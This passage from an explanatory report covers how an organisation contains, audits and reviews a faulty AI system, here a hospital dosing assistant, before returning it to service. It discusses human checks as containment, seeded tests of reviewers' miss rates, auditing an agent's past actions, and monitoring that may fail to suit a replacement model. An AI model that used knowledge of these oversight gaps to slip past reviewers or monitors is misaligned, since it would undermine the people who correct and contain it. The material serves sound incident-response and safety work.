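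Money also tends to push decision-makers towards an early return. Vietnam Investment Review (2013) reported that the FAA's April directive cited the "significant economic burden" of the grounding and took effect without waiting for public comment. The burden was a legitimate reason, since grounded aircraft harm people who did nothing wrong. But the airlines could easily measure it, unlike the chance that the new design would fail, which nobody could measure. Once a system is earning money again, its owner also has less reason to keep paying for the investigation.

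Human checks are the usual form of containment for AI, and a hospital can test them much as Boeing tested its box. It could put 100 deliberately wrong suggestions into the pharmacists' queue, with someone standing by to remove any they miss. If the pharmacists catch all 100, their true miss rate is below about 3%. If the hospital also turns the assistant off the first time they catch a dangerous suggestion, a relapse has at most about a 3% chance of injuring a patient before the shutdown.

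Having a person check each of the model's suggestions is good protection for a few days. The protection weakens over months, because people who see hundreds of correct suggestions start to expect the next one to be correct. The model also saves little work under this arrangement, because a pharmacist who checks each dose properly does nearly everything she would do without it.

Returning a model to service on containment alone is reasonable when the worst outcome is limited and testers have deliberately triggered it with the containment in place. A customer chatbot that can't issue refunds or see private records would often qualify, if the company can tolerate some wrong answers. A dosing assistant would qualify only for a short trial with full checks. An agent with broad access to other systems shouldn't return this way, because nobody can list everything it might do.

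### Repairing the harm before restarting

While the engineers repair the model, other staff have to find and remedy the harm it has already done. Carlucci and colleagues derive a strict rule for AI systems that did damage while their capabilities exceeded their safeguards, or acted faster than their overseers could intervene. The developer must halt the system, audit everything it did in that period, remedy the harm, and fix or validate the safeguards before running it again.

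The rule to audit before restarting comes from an analysis of what could go wrong with a coding agent inside an AI company and what would prevent it, not from a study of actual restarts. It isn't a legal requirement, but there are good reasons to follow it. A patient may still be taking a wrong dose, and the restarted model may read its old errors in patients' records and repeat them. The mistakes the audit finds also make good test cases for the repair.

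Auditing the model's past suggestions is difficult because there can be so many. Suppose the dosing assistant was faulty for three weeks and made 100,800 suggestions. At 30 seconds each, pharmacists would need 840 hours to check them all. If the fallback process is already exhausting them, the audit could cause new mistakes.

The hospital could first check the 5% of suggestions that involve the most dangerous drugs, which takes 42 hours. Checking a random 300 of the remaining 95,760 can't show that the other patients are safe. If all 300 are fine, the share of harmful suggestions among the rest is likely below 1%, but 1% would still be more than 950 suggestions. The hospital should finish the full check even if it takes months, and a simple program that compares each dose with the printed tables could do much of it in an afternoon.

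For an agent with access to many systems, the full audit should come before any restart. One forgotten account or scheduled job could let the same failure happen again, and a sample of 300 actions would probably miss it.

Once an error is found in a patient's record, somebody still has to tell the patient, arrange any treatment, and correct the copies sent to the family doctor and the pharmacy. If customers lost money, the operator should refund them first and settle with the developer later, because customers can't be expected to wait for two companies to agree on whose bug it was.

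### Reviewing the incident

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident. The review should set out the timeline and causes, assess how well people detected, contained and recovered from the failure, and give each improvement an owner and a deadline.

After an AI failure, the model may be off for months, so the hospital should not wait until the incident is resolved to hold its first review. It should hold that review within two weeks of the end of the emergency, while people still remember what they did, and use it to deal with problems such as slow phone calls and missing staff. It should hold a second review after the assistant has returned or the hospital has given it up, because it can't judge the repair before then.

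The Coalition also wants these reviews to look for weaknesses in the system instead of someone to blame. Staff who fear punishment are likely to leave things out, and the hospital needs to know if a nurse saw a strange dose on the first day and said nothing. But the people who were harmed may reasonably want someone held responsible. A hospital can handle misconduct in a separate process, as long as it doesn't promise staff that nothing they say will have consequences.

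Reviewers should also compare the hospital's estimates with what happened. If pharmacists caught 60% of dangerous errors but the plan assumed 75%, the hospital underestimated the harm of losing the model. The assistant may belong higher in the restoration order, and the fallback needs more staff.

Engineers should also test every new alarm against the original incident by replaying the saved prompts and answers to see when the alarm would have gone off. If the hospital took three weeks to notice the fault and the new alarm would have taken two, the alarm is still too slow. Carlucci and colleagues warn that monitoring tuned to one model may not suit its replacement, so engineers should repeat this test whenever the developer changes the model.
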